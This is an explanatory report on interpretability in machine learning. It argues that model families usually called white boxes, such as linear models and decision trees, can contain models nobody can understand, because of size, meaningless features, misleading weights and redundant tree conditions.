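# White-box and black-box models: why one model family can contain both

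## What do "white box", "black box" and "model family" mean?

In machine learning, a model is called a white box if a person can follow how it works and a black box if not. The distinction matters when someone has to give reasons for a prediction, as a bank does when it turns down a loan or a court when it refuses parole. Textbooks and surveys usually apply the labels to whole types of model, classing linear models and decision trees as white boxes and neural networks and large collections of trees as black boxes. Whether that makes sense depends on what exactly the label describes.

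### Models, parameters and families

A model is a function that turns an input into a prediction. Consider one that estimates the price of a house from its floor area, x₁, and its number of bedrooms, x₂:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Here y is the predicted price, and w₁, w₂ and b are the parameters, the numbers that the formula leaves open. The *Introduction* to Dive into Deep Learning, an online textbook, calls parameters "knobs" that change a program's behaviour. A model is a program with its knobs fixed. A family of models is the set of all input–output mappings that different knob settings can produce, and a learning algorithm uses data to choose a setting.

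The family is therefore the formula with w₁, w₂ and b left open, and each choice of numbers gives one member. In an invented example, if w₁ is 2,000, w₂ is 10,000 and b is 50,000, the model predicts a price of 280,000 for a three-bedroom house of 100 square metres. If w₁ is 1,500, w₂ is 25,000 and b is unchanged, it predicts 275,000. The second model adds much more to the price for each bedroom, but it belongs to the same family because it has the same form.

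The textbook defines a family by one fixed set of parameters. People who call linear models interpretable use "family" more broadly, to include linear models with any number of features (the measured quantities that make up the input). In this broad sense, a family is all models that share a form, and its members can differ enormously in size. The house-price model is linear and has three parameters. The same textbook gives the example of a 200 by 200 pixel colour photograph, which consists of 120,000 numbers. A linear model that takes such a photograph as its input has 120,000 weights and a constant. Similarly, "decision trees" covers both a tree with three endpoints and a tree with three thousand. The broad sense matters here because it is the one people generally use when they call a family a white box or a black box.

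### Two senses of "white box"

"White box" has a second meaning in software testing and security, where it describes what an outsider may look at. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies this meaning to AI audits. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the system draws its answer. White-box access lets the auditor see everything inside the model, including the weights (the usual name for a neural network's parameters), the intermediate values computed on the way to an output, and the gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. It also lets the auditor train the model further.

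Auditors disagree on exactly what white-box access includes. Casper and colleagues put source code, documentation and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the source code and training procedure as part of white-box access, along with the weights, but typically not the training data. Under either definition, white-box access depends on the developer's permission, which the developer can give by publishing a file.

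Researchers who write about interpretability usually mean something else. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls a predictor a black box when people cannot understand the reasoning behind the function, so a model can still be a black box after its file is published. Yet the same survey opens by describing black boxes as systems that hide their internal logic from the user, which sounds more like a matter of access. Much of the literature switches between the two meanings in this way.

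A model can be a white box in either sense and a black box in the other. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a large language model, a neural network that produces text. Anyone with enough hardware can run it, inspect every number in it, compute its gradients and retrain it, so by the access standard it is a white box. But no person can work through the billions of multiplications behind a single reply, and very few of the numbers have a meaning anyone could state, so by the standard of understanding it is a black box. Casper and colleagues list interpretability research among the things that white-box access makes possible, which means that access lets researchers begin the work of understanding a model.

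COMPAS, a proprietary score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, is the opposite case. US courts use it in parole and bail decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that a black box can be a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, and she places COMPAS only in the proprietary group. She argues from its documentation that the model would be interpretable if its owner disclosed it. This is open to some doubt, since by her own count the computation needs more than 130 factors, but the obstacle she identifies is a trade secret, which disclosure would remove.

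*Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*, a series of blog posts by bcmullins (2020), uses "black box" for a model whose inner workings the user happens not to know, and "opaque" for a model that can't be understood by inspecting its contents. The proposal is sensible, but it goes against common usage, and keeping to common usage is simpler. In this report, a white-box model is one whose workings a person can follow, and a black-box model is one whose workings a person cannot follow even with every parameter in view. Access to the parameters alone is called open access.

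### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

"Following" a model's working is an imprecise idea. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) divides it into notions that apply to the whole model, its parts and the algorithm that trained it.

- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Example: a linear model with five non-zero weights, which takes five multiplications and a sum.
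- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Example: a step in a decision tree that picks out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Example: for a linear model one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet, whereas modern deep learning offers no such guarantee.

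Lipton admits that the word "reasonable" in the definition of simulatability is subjective, though he thinks the limits of human cognition restrict how much people can disagree about it. He also points out that a tree's total size can be very different from the work needed to make one prediction. A single prediction uses only one path from top to bottom, so a person might be able to trace any given case through a tree that is too large to understand as a whole.

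A model can have one of these properties and lack another. The linear model on 120,000 pixel values keeps its guarantee about training, but nobody will compute its output by hand. A three-term linear model on features whose names the data owner has removed is easy to compute but impossible to interpret, because decomposability requires meaningful inputs. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) require only decomposability for interpreting a model by its components, and say that the user need not understand the whole model. This is a much weaker requirement than simulatability, so two people who apply the two standards to the same large model can reach different conclusions about it without either making a mistake.

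The three notions also differ in whether they apply to a model family or a particular model. A proof that training converges holds for linear models generally, given a suitable training objective and data, so the family can be called transparent in that respect. Whether a person can work through the arithmetic in a reasonable time depends on the particular model. Lipton concludes that none of linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees is intrinsically interpretable. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of roughly 400 contributions, adopt his three categories and add that what counts as clear depends on the audience.

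### The main families and their usual labels

A decision tree is a branching series of tests on features, in which every path ends at a leaf that holds a prediction. A person can use one by starting at the top and following the answers down. *Decision Trees*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, includes a complete tree with two tests and three leaves, trained on measurements of iris flowers. If the petal is at most 0.80 cm wide, the tree predicts class 0; if it is wider than that but at most 1.75 cm, class 1; otherwise, class 2.

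A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules with a default at the end. The first rule whose condition holds gives the prediction. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three priors, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules in data from Florida, although they look like rules a person might have written from experience.

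Linear models have the same form as the house-price formula, and some are even simpler. Rudin gives a scoring system for the risk of arrest within three years of release. Four conditions, such as having at least two prior arrests, add one point each, and being 40 or older at release subtracts one. A total of −1 corresponds to a risk of 11.9 per cent, and a total of 4 to 95.3 per cent. The points are the weights of a linear model whose training algorithm could choose only whole numbers between −10 and 10.

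An additive model replaces each product in the linear model with a function of one feature, so that y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + b. Because each function depends on only one feature, a reader can plot it alone and see what that feature contributes at every value. If every plot is a straight line, the model is linear.

An ensemble combines the votes or outputs of several models. A random forest, for example, is an ensemble of decision trees, each trained on a different part of the data. A large forest can contain thousands of trees.

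A neural network passes numbers through layers of connected units. Each unit typically computes a weighted sum of its inputs, much like the house-price formula, then applies a non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. A deep network has several such layers between input and output.

Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the small set of models recognised as interpretable in the literature, and Rudin calls additive models a known interpretable form. Guidotti and colleagues count neural networks, ensembles of trees and support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin) among the black boxes that researchers try to explain. The scikit-learn page makes the same division, listing the use of a "white box model" as an advantage of decision trees and giving an artificial neural network as an example of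 a black box. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call deep networks black boxes because they have hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. That reason is about size, so it applies to the large networks that people build in practice, not to every network in the family.

Black-box model families consist largely of white-box parts, combined in large numbers. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and most of the arithmetic inside a neural network is the same as in a linear model.

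### Surrogates and fidelity

Much of the practical weight of the labels falls on surrogates. A surrogate is a simple model that somebody trains to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one, in order to explain it. Molnar and colleagues describe the basic procedure: treat the complicated model as a closed system, collect its outputs on a set of inputs, train an interpretable model on those pairs, and then read the interpretable model. Fidelity is the measure of how closely the copy matches the original. For a model that sorts cases into classes, the simplest version is

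fidelity = (inputs on which surrogate and original agree) ÷ (all inputs tested)

Accuracy uses the same arithmetic but compares predictions with the truth. If a neural network rejects a creditworthy applicant and the surrogate does too, the case raises the surrogate's fidelity but lowers its accuracy. A fidelity figure holds only for the inputs used to measure it, so a surrogate that agrees with the original on 90 per cent of last year's applicants may agree much less often on a different population.

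People who explain a neural network with a decision tree usually choose a tree because decision trees, as a family, are considered readable. But the particular tree a reader gets may have three leaves or three thousand, and bcmullins remarks in passing that not all instances of the commonly interpretable models are interpretable. So it is unclear whether "white box" describes a model family or an individual model.

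## What makes a model family count as interpretable?

A whole model family is usually called a white box because of its form. Every linear model adds up weighted features, and every decision tree sends each case down a single path, whatever data it was trained on. A reader therefore knows some things about the model before seeing any of its numbers. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls such models "glass-box" and describes them as interpretable by construction but possibly less accurate, because the restriction that helps the reader also limits the patterns the model can fit.

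### What each form guarantees

In a linear model, raising a feature with weight w by one unit always changes the score by w, whatever the values of the other features. Molnar and colleagues explain that this is why a reader can interpret the weights as effects.

The guarantee covers only the score. Many linear models add a further step, such as a cut-off that turns the score into a yes or no, or the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns a score s into a probability. With the logistic function, equal changes in the score can change the probability by very different amounts, so the weights don't measure effects on the probability. A fall in the score from 2 to −2 lowers the probability from 88 to 12 per cent, while a fall from 10 to 6 lowers it only from 99.995 to 99.75 per cent.

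In an additive model, a feature's effect can vary with its own value but not with the other features. For example, a person's first late payment might count for more than their fifth. One chart per feature therefore shows the whole model. The functions behind the charts can be complicated. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) mentions smooth curves, trees and even ensembles of trees. This does little harm to interpretability, because a function of one feature can be plotted in full. A common extension adds functions of two features at a time, which a reader can view as coloured maps. With 30 features there are 435 possible pairs, so there can quickly be too many maps to read.

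In a decision tree, one path decides each case, and a reader can ignore the rest. A rule set is an unordered collection of if-then rules. Several rules can apply to the same case, so a rule set needs a voting scheme to settle conflicts. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) consider trees more interpretable than rule sets because trees need no such scheme.

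A rule list puts its rules in order and applies only the first one that matches, which avoids conflicts. The drawback is that a rule far down the list is narrower than its wording suggests, since it applies only to cases that every earlier rule has missed. Burkart and Huber describe a variant, the falling rule list, in which the probability of the outcome of interest goes down with each rule, so readers can also tell from two rules' positions which one covers the likelier cases.

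A nearest-neighbour model stores training cases and predicts by a vote or an average among the k cases most similar to the new one. It can show which cases it used. In an example from Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, the model predicts whether a patient has Covid-19 from lung capacity and the carbon monoxide in the patient's breath. Of the five most similar stored patients, only the least similar had Covid-19, so the model predicts that the new patient does not. A doctor can look up the five records and judge whether those patients really resemble the new one.

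Surveys disagree about whether this is enough. Burkart and Huber count nearest-neighbour models as interpretable, as does the 2025 comparison. Kotsiantis (2007), cited in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019), rated their interpretability very poor, on a level with neural networks. They may disagree partly because a nearest-neighbour model provides evidence for each prediction but no summary of the model. It contains only stored cases and a measure of similarity, with no weights or rules, so it shows little about how it treats people in general.

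### One loan applicant, two models

An invented example shows how the guarantees differ in practice. A bank records each applicant's income, in tens of thousands, and number of late payments. The applicant here has an income of 4 and one late payment. The bank's linear model is

score = 3 + 2(income) − 4(late payments), accept at 5 or more

so the applicant's score is 3 + 8 − 4 = 7, and the bank accepts. A decision tree for the same task rejects anyone with two or more late payments and otherwise accepts if income is at least 3. It also accepts this applicant. One more late payment would bring the score down to 3, and both models would then reject.

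Each feature's effect on the score is easy to see. A late payment subtracts 4 points for every applicant and a unit of income adds 2, so two units of income make up for one late payment. The applicant is 2 points above the acceptance threshold. The whole model simplifies to "accept if income is at least 1 plus twice the number of late payments", so an applicant with two late payments needs an income of at least 5.

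In the tree, the effect of a late payment depends on the applicant's income and how many late payments they already have. A first late payment changes nothing. A second turns an acceptance into a rejection if income is at least 3, but makes no difference at lower incomes because the tree already rejects those applicants.

But the tree shows more clearly which facts settled the case. Someone with two late payments can see that these alone led to the rejection and that no income would have prevented it. In the linear model, a high enough income outweighs any number of late payments. If incomes in the data stop at 10, five late payments do guarantee a rejection, since the best possible score is then 3 + 20 − 20 = 3. But the reader has to work that out by trying the highest income, and the calculation gets longer with many features.

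Either model is easy to understand completely because it has only two features and a handful of numbers. Its form also makes certain kinds of question quick to answer, and those kinds differ between families. Later theorems on the difficulty of explaining models make this precise.

### What neural networks and ensembles lack

A general neural network has neither of the features that make the loan models easy to read. Suppose that one unit in a small network computes

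h = max(0, income − 2(late payments))

For the applicant above, h is 4 − 2 = 2. A second late payment reduces it to 0, and a third has no effect. For someone with an income of 10 and one late payment, h is 8, and the second and third late payments each reduce it by 2. The effect of a late payment therefore depends on income. With many such units in several layers, the effect of any feature can depend on all the others, and the form does not restrict how it does so.

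It is also unclear what h represents. The training algorithm selected the formula for h because it reduced the error, so nothing ensures that a name like "income after penalties" fits. In a large network, most units combine hundreds or thousands of quantities that have no names either. Burkart and Huber describe the parameters of deep networks as often abstract and disconnected from the real world.

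Researchers can sometimes work out afterwards what part of a network means. For example, Molnar and colleagues mention generating or looking for images that strongly activate one part of an image-recognition network. They acknowledge that this kind of analysis blurs the line between interpretable and black-box models. However, its findings are about one particular network, and the model's form does not guarantee them.

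Ensembles of trees have a different problem. Each test in a random forest, such as "income at least 3", is as clear as it would be in a single tree, but the forest's prediction doesn't follow a single path. If the forest has 500 trees and each applies ten tests, a prediction depends on 5,000 tests. Some trees will vote to accept and others to reject, and no short list of conditions explains the majority vote.

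This may be why experts disagree about how interpretable ensembles are. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) rank common kinds of model by interpretability. They call deep networks barely interpretable because anyone can inspect the code, but following it is about as hopeless as predicting a pseudo-random number generator by hand. They call ensembles of decision trees "somewhat interpretable" because their simple components make it possible to understand how inputs determine the output. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues list ensembles as uninterpretable, along with neural networks, which gives more weight to the difficulty of understanding the whole model than to the clarity of its parts.

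### The case for judging by form

If a model's form guarantees something for every setting of its parameters, interpretability seems to belong to the form. In a review for physicists, Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and they argue that it is primarily a feature of the model's form and not of its parameter values. Their example is Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to a constant, G. The law is equally interpretable whether G is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1. A physicist can even predict from the law's form that closed orbits exist, without knowing G or looking at any data.

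The loan score behaves the same way. If the bank retrains the model and the weight on late payments goes from −4 to −6, the applicant's score drops from 7 to 5, but the loan officer reads the new model as she read the old one. A bank that retrains every month can therefore commit in advance to a model whose effects add up, without having to inspect each new model first.

Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues write that black-box behaviour often comes from the family of functions, not from the learning algorithm, so they propose searching for models within interpretable families. According to Molnar and colleagues, statisticians have long restricted their models beforehand, whereas machine-learning practitioners tend to start with flexible models and use performance on held-out data to decide how complex the final one should be.

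The argument works well for Newton's law, but it is weaker as a defence of family labels. The form of Newton's law fixes its length at one constant, two masses and a distance, while the label "linear model" covers models of any length. One can accept everything Gambhir and colleagues write about form and still doubt that a linear model with 5,000 features is interpretable. They would probably doubt it too, since their examples of interpretable machine-learning models are "shallow" decision trees and "simple" linear models. They also compare interpretability to the length of a model's description, and they start from the axiom that machine-learning models differ from classical ones only in size.

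Parameter values also matter more in machine learning than the example suggests. Gambhir and colleagues write "primarily" because some special values, such as zero, make a model simpler, and they note that even a dense neural network becomes trivial if all its parameters are zero. This may be a curiosity in physics, but people in machine learning deliberately produce zeros. The lasso, a training method that Molnar and colleagues cite, shrinks the weights of a linear model until many are exactly zero. If a model has 1,000 features but only six non-zero weights, those values reduce the number of terms a reader has to deal with from 1,000 to six.

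Gambhir and colleagues deliberately leave domain knowledge out of their definition of interpretability. They use "explainability" for whether anyone can connect a parameter to known facts about the world. A model with nameless features can therefore be interpretable in their sense, even though it fails Lipton's test of decomposability. So some of the disagreement about form is about what "interpretable" means. They also warn that their ranking is subjective, because the designer or user decides what they can interpret, and that judgment depends on more than the model's formula.

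### Interpretable to whom?

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability relative to a user. It compares two routes from an input to an answer. In the first, the model computes an output, which is then translated into the user's terms. In the second, the input is translated into the user's terms, and the user works out the answer without the model. The model is interpretable for that user, under that translation, if both routes give the same answer for every input.

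One example is a model that classifies objects by two inputs, each 0 or 1. The first input translates to "the object is a one", the second to "it is red", and an output of 1 to "even". For inputs (0, 0), the model outputs 1, or "even". A person who is told "not a one, not red", and who knows that the only other possible digit is zero, also concludes "even". *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) applies the same criterion to models that output probabilities.

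It follows that any function, from any family, is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a user whose reasoning matches. The same function can be interpretable for one user and not for another. Interpretability also comes in degrees, since the two routes may agree on only some inputs. If a loan officer can predict the score model's decision for every applicant without late payments but gets confused by the others, the model is partly interpretable for her.

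The definition's weakness is that it compares only answers. A large neural network that happened to make the same decisions as the three-leaf loan tree would count as equally interpretable, even though nobody could follow the network's arithmetic. Barbiero and colleagues partly fix this in an appendix, where they also ask for "functional transparency", meaning that users should be able to change the parameters and still foresee the result. The loan officer passes this test if she can tell that a weight of −6 in place of −4 would give the applicant a score of 5. This is very close to the point about Newton's law, because someone who understands the form can handle any value of the constant.

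Form also matters in their account because checking the definition directly would mean comparing the two routes on every possible input, and the number of inputs doubles with each yes-or-no feature. For a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels, it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. That is far too many to check, although it is far below the number of atoms in the observable universe, not above it as they write. They therefore look for properties that shorten the task. Two of these are compositionality, which means that the model consists of simpler functions, and sparsity, which means that each of those functions has few inputs. For example, each test in the loan tree uses one feature, while a unit in an ordinary network layer uses every output of the previous layer.

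The two positions are closer than they first appear. Barbiero and colleagues are right that a model can only be interpretable to someone, but no one could show that a model of realistic size is interpretable to a given person without relying partly on its structure.

### How complexity grows in each family

As a model grows, its structure is less help in understanding it, and how quickly that help declines depends on the model family. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues distinguish local complexity, which is what a person must go through to follow one prediction, from global complexity, which is what they must go through to understand the whole model.

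| Family | Local complexity | Global complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and additive models | Coefficients that influence the prediction | Number and magnitude of all coefficients, plus any curves and interactions |
| Rule models | Conditions in the rule that applies | Number of rules and their length |
| Decision trees | Tests on one path, at most the depth of the tree | Leaves, nodes and depth |
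| Nearest-neighbour models | Neighbours retrieved | Stored cases, plus the cost of comparing them |

By both measures, the size of the loan score is two coefficients. The loan tree has three leaves, and a prediction takes at most two tests. The distinction hardly matters for models this small, but it matters a great deal for large ones. A balanced tree with ten levels of tests has 1,024 leaves, yet each prediction takes only ten tests. In a linear model with 1,024 non-zero weights, each feature that is non-zero in the case adds a term, so a single prediction can require all 1,024. A nearest-neighbour model can hold a million cases, and each prediction can still be explained with five of them.

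Some of these measures can mislead. A coefficient's magnitude depends on the units, so recording income in pounds instead of tens of thousands of pounds changes the coefficient without making the model easier or harder to read. For rule lists, counting only the conditions in the rule that applies gives too low a figure, because the reader also has to confirm that all the earlier rules failed. The counts are useful for comparing two models from the same family, but it is much less clear how to compare ten tests in a tree with ten terms in a sum.

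Two model families can both be labelled "inherently interpretable" but meet different standards. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, counts ordinary decision trees as simulatable, but only after limiting their depth. It counts additive models as decomposable, even when they are computationally complex, because a reader can still view each effect separately.

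### What the form can and cannot secure

A model family's form can restrict how every member combines its parts, including members that nobody has trained yet. It can require that effects add up, that each case follows a single path, or that rules apply in a fixed order. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It describes decision trees in general as modular, meaning that a reader can interpret the parts independently, and as having a decision process that users can trace, but it says that sparsity has to come from limits on the number of features and the size of the tree.

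A broad white-box family therefore does not limit the size of its models, and it can include some that no person could follow. A narrower family can set a limit. Burkart and Huber's example of a set of interpretable models is "decision trees of depth 3", not decision trees in general. If each test has two outcomes, a tree of that depth has at most seven tests and eight leaves. They write that even models from the interpretable families must be sparse, small and simple if people are to understand them easily. A depth limit makes this condition part of the family's definition, but it excludes most of what people mean by "decision tree".

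Restricting a model's form cannot make its inputs meaningful. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues require every feature to have a meaning that is clear to the user without further explanation, and they assume that such features can always be found or constructed. This is reasonable for a table with columns for age and income. For images, constructing the features is most of the difficulty, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself and somebody first has to turn pixels into objects or regions. Burkart and Huber repeat a related warning from Lipton that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the performance of deep networks, and that these features can be harder to understand than the raw data.

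A model's form also doesn't guarantee that its readers will understand it. Burkart and Huber distinguish people subject to a decision, experts in the field of application, system developers and AI specialists. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan needs a short, simple explanation. A doctor may prefer a precise diagnosis to a vague one and even take offence at an explanation that is too simple. A loan officer who has never seen a logarithm will not understand a model that uses the log of income, even if it has only two terms.

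## How can a white-box family contain models that nobody can understand?

Lipton argues that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a linear model with enough features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. He estimates that people's views of how much calculation is reasonable differ by several orders of magnitude at most. That is a wide range (three orders of magnitude is a factor of 1,000), but a model from a white-box family can still require more calculation than anyone would consider reasonable.

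A white-box model can be incomprehensible, most obviously because of its size. But even a model with three parts can be incomprehensible if nobody knows what its inputs mean, and people can misjudge which features matter even in a small model with familiar inputs.

### Size

A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no tests on every path has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, leaves. Someone who needs five seconds per test can follow a single prediction in under two minutes. Reading all the leaves at five seconds each would take about 61 days without a break, and the reader would forget most of them before finishing.

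Being able to follow one path doesn't help with questions about the whole tree. Suppose a regulator asks whether the tree ever rejects someone with no late payments. The answer could depend on any of the million leaves, so somebody has to check them all. A computer can do this quickly, but then the regulator is relying on a program's report rather than her own understanding of the tree.

A tree normally needs at least one training case per leaf, so only a very large dataset could produce a million leaves. Smaller trees can still be too big to read. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports one with 9,969 nodes (tests and leaves together) and a depth of 60. ITI, an established tree-learning program, built it from a public dataset, and the tree's predictions were right 76 per cent of the time. A single prediction from a tree like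 this can take dozens of tests.

Additive models grow differently, by adding plots. With 50 features there are 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 possible pairs, so a model that includes every pairwise interaction has 1,225 maps as well as its 50 curves. Each prediction is the sum of one value from each of these 1,275 plots, and a reader who spent a minute on each plot would need more than 21 hours to look at them all. The model is still decomposable, but even a much smaller one would be too large to be simulatable.

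The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treats Lipton's three notions as levels of transparency, and a model can move from one to the next as it grows. A decision tree counts as simulatable while a person can manage the whole of it. Once it is too large for that, it is only decomposable, since a reader can still make sense of each test. If it grows further and its tests combine features in complicated ways, only algorithmic transparency is left. Linear models go through the same stages as their variables and interactions multiply, until nobody can analyse them without mathematical tools. The survey describes the boundaries only in words, so readers can't use it to decide whether a tree with 40 leaves is simulatable. Experiments with readers, covered in a later section, give a better idea of where the limits lie.

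Vidal and Ferry (2026) reach a similar position in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. They count the usual white-box families as transparent, but when they need something to optimise, they use simplicity as a practical stand-in, meaning a compact model with few features and few interactions. For example, a training algorithm can minimise error while allowing at most ten non-zero weights.

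Such limits are necessary because ordinary training does not aim for small models. If an extra feature or branch reduces the error, the algorithm will usually add it. Vidal and Ferry note that even when practitioners select features, they do so mostly for accuracy. Finding the best small model is also hard. Fifty candidate features have 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, about 10¹⁵, and choosing the best subset for a linear model is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the number of features. Modern solvers still handle many practical cases, and one recent method works with up to 100,000 candidate features. Practitioners can therefore often find a small white-box model if they deliberately limit its size.

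### Inputs without meaning

However small a model is, it can fail Lipton's test of decomposability because its features are anonymous or heavily engineered. Suppose a lender buys data about its applicants from a broker who has replaced the column names with codes, and trains this model:

score = 3(F1) − 2(F4), accept at 5 or more

Anybody can do the arithmetic, but when an applicant learns that her F4 was too high, neither she nor the lender can tell whether the figure is correct, whether it is fair to consider, or how she could change it.

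Engineered features, which people or programs compute from the original data, can hide a model's real size. A common technique replaces many columns with a few weighted sums of them. If a lender condenses 30 columns into three such sums and trains a linear model on those, the model appears to have three weights, but its features contain 90 more. A reader can recover this model's true size by multiplying everything out, which gives an equivalent linear model with up to 30 weights on the original columns. Features that use ratios, logarithms or products may not simplify this way.

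In the extreme case, a feature is the output of another model. A tree that accepts everyone whose neural-network risk score is below 0.3 is formally a decision tree, with only one test and two leaves, but understanding its decisions requires understanding how the network computes the score.

People build complicated features because linear models often need them to match deep networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. Lipton cites his earlier study of hospital records, in which linear models came close to the performance of recurrent neural networks (networks for sequences) only when they were no longer decomposable. Choosing a linear model over a deep network can therefore mean gaining training that provably converges but losing meaningful inputs. This applies more to hospital records, where a raw value might be a heart rate, than to photographs.

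Engineered features can still be easy to understand. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression is a linear model whose score is converted into a probability by the logistic function. According to Lipton, FICO's features include indicators of whether a value, such as the number of late payments, falls into a certain range. These indicators turn one column into several, which adds weights to the model. But "between two and four late payments" is about as easy to understand as the number itself, and using ranges lets a linear model treat the first late payment differently from the fifth.

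### Small linear models with misleading weights

A linear model can have only two features, both perfectly clear, and still give a reader the wrong idea. Imagine a weighbridge that records x₁, the weight of a loaded lorry, and x₂, the weight of the same lorry when empty. Somebody trains a linear model to predict the weight of the load. The best model is obviously

load = x₁ − x₂

so the empty lorry has a weight of −1 in the formula. A reader who takes the sign as a sign of association will conclude that heavier lorries carry lighter loads. But suppose that heavy and light lorries carry the same loads on average. Then x₂ says nothing at all about the load, and its weight is −1 only because it cancels the part of x₁ that has nothing to do with the load.

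Let x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the signal the model should predict and n is noise independent of s. Let s and n each have mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear predictions of s are then as follows.

| Features available | Best prediction of s | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ only | x₁/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 0 |

x₂ is useless for prediction on its own, so the best prediction ignores it, but combined with x₁ it removes the error completely. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable, because it suppresses irrelevant variation in another feature. This can happen whenever one instrument records a signal plus background noise and a second records mainly the background. A doctor who looked at the weights to find out where the signal comes from would consider the second instrument as important as the first.

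Leaving out a feature can also mislead. Lipton writes that the association between vaccination and the risk of flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Suppose that vaccination halves the risk in every age group, but that old people have a higher initial risk and are more likely to get vaccinated. A model that leaves out age could then associate vaccination with a higher risk of flu.

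| Group | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 cases among 800 (10%) | 40 cases among 200 (20%) |
| Young | 4 cases among 200 (2%) | 32 cases among 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 cases among 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 cases among 1,000 (7.2%) |

A linear model with vaccination as its only feature gives that feature a weight of +1.2 percentage points, as if the vaccine caused flu. Adding age group changes the weight to −6 points, the average of the reductions among the old and the young. Both models fit their data correctly and are about as small as a model can be.

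These models are still white boxes in the sense of this report, since anyone can follow how they work. People go wrong when they use the model to draw conclusions about the world. A weight can always safely be read as the change in the prediction when one feature goes up by one unit and all the others stay the same. In the weighbridge example, this means comparing two lorries with the same loaded weight, so the one that is heavier when empty has the lighter load. Most people can keep that condition in mind with two features, but it is much harder with 20 correlated features, because they have to imagine 19 of them staying constant when they normally change together.

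The problem matters most to people who study a model to learn about its subject, such as researchers looking for the causes of a disease. Someone who only wants to check how a bank calculated a score can use the same weights without trouble.

### Unnecessary conditions in tree paths

Decision trees have no weights, and the usual explanation of a prediction is the path that led to it. But a path can include conditions that made no difference. The loan tree from the previous section rejects anyone with two or more late payments and otherwise accepts if income is at least 3. An applicant with an income of 2 and no late payments follows the path "fewer than two late payments, and income below 3, so reject". This makes her good payment record look like part of the reason for the rejection, even though the tree rejects everyone with an income below 3.

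A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that determines the prediction, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if dropping any value would allow the prediction to change. Here "income below 3" is a minimal sufficient reason, and the path contains one unnecessary condition.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) uses an abstract version of the same tree. The tree computes "x₁ or x₂", where each feature is 0 or 1 and the output is 1 if at least one feature is 1. In the loan tree, x₁ stands for two or more late payments, x₂ for an income below 3, and an output of 1 for rejection. The tree tests x₁ first and outputs 1 if x₁ is 1. Otherwise, it tests x₂. When x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the path includes both values, although x₂ = 1 is enough to make the output 1. Testing x₂ first only moves the unnecessary condition to the path where x₂ is 0 and x₁ is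 1.

In their 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues prove that this can get arbitrarily bad. Their theorem concerns the function "x₁ or x₂ or … or x_m", which outputs 1 if any of m features is 1. Every decision tree that computes it exactly has a path with m tests on which a single feature is a sufficient reason. The proof follows the construction of the tree:

- The tree has to test some feature first. If the feature is 1, the output is 1 and the path ends.
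- If it is 0, the tree still has to compute the same function for the other m − 1 features, so it is in the same position as before with one feature fewer.
- This repeats until one feature is left. The path on which every earlier feature was 0 and the last one is 1 contains m tests, but the last value alone guarantees the output.

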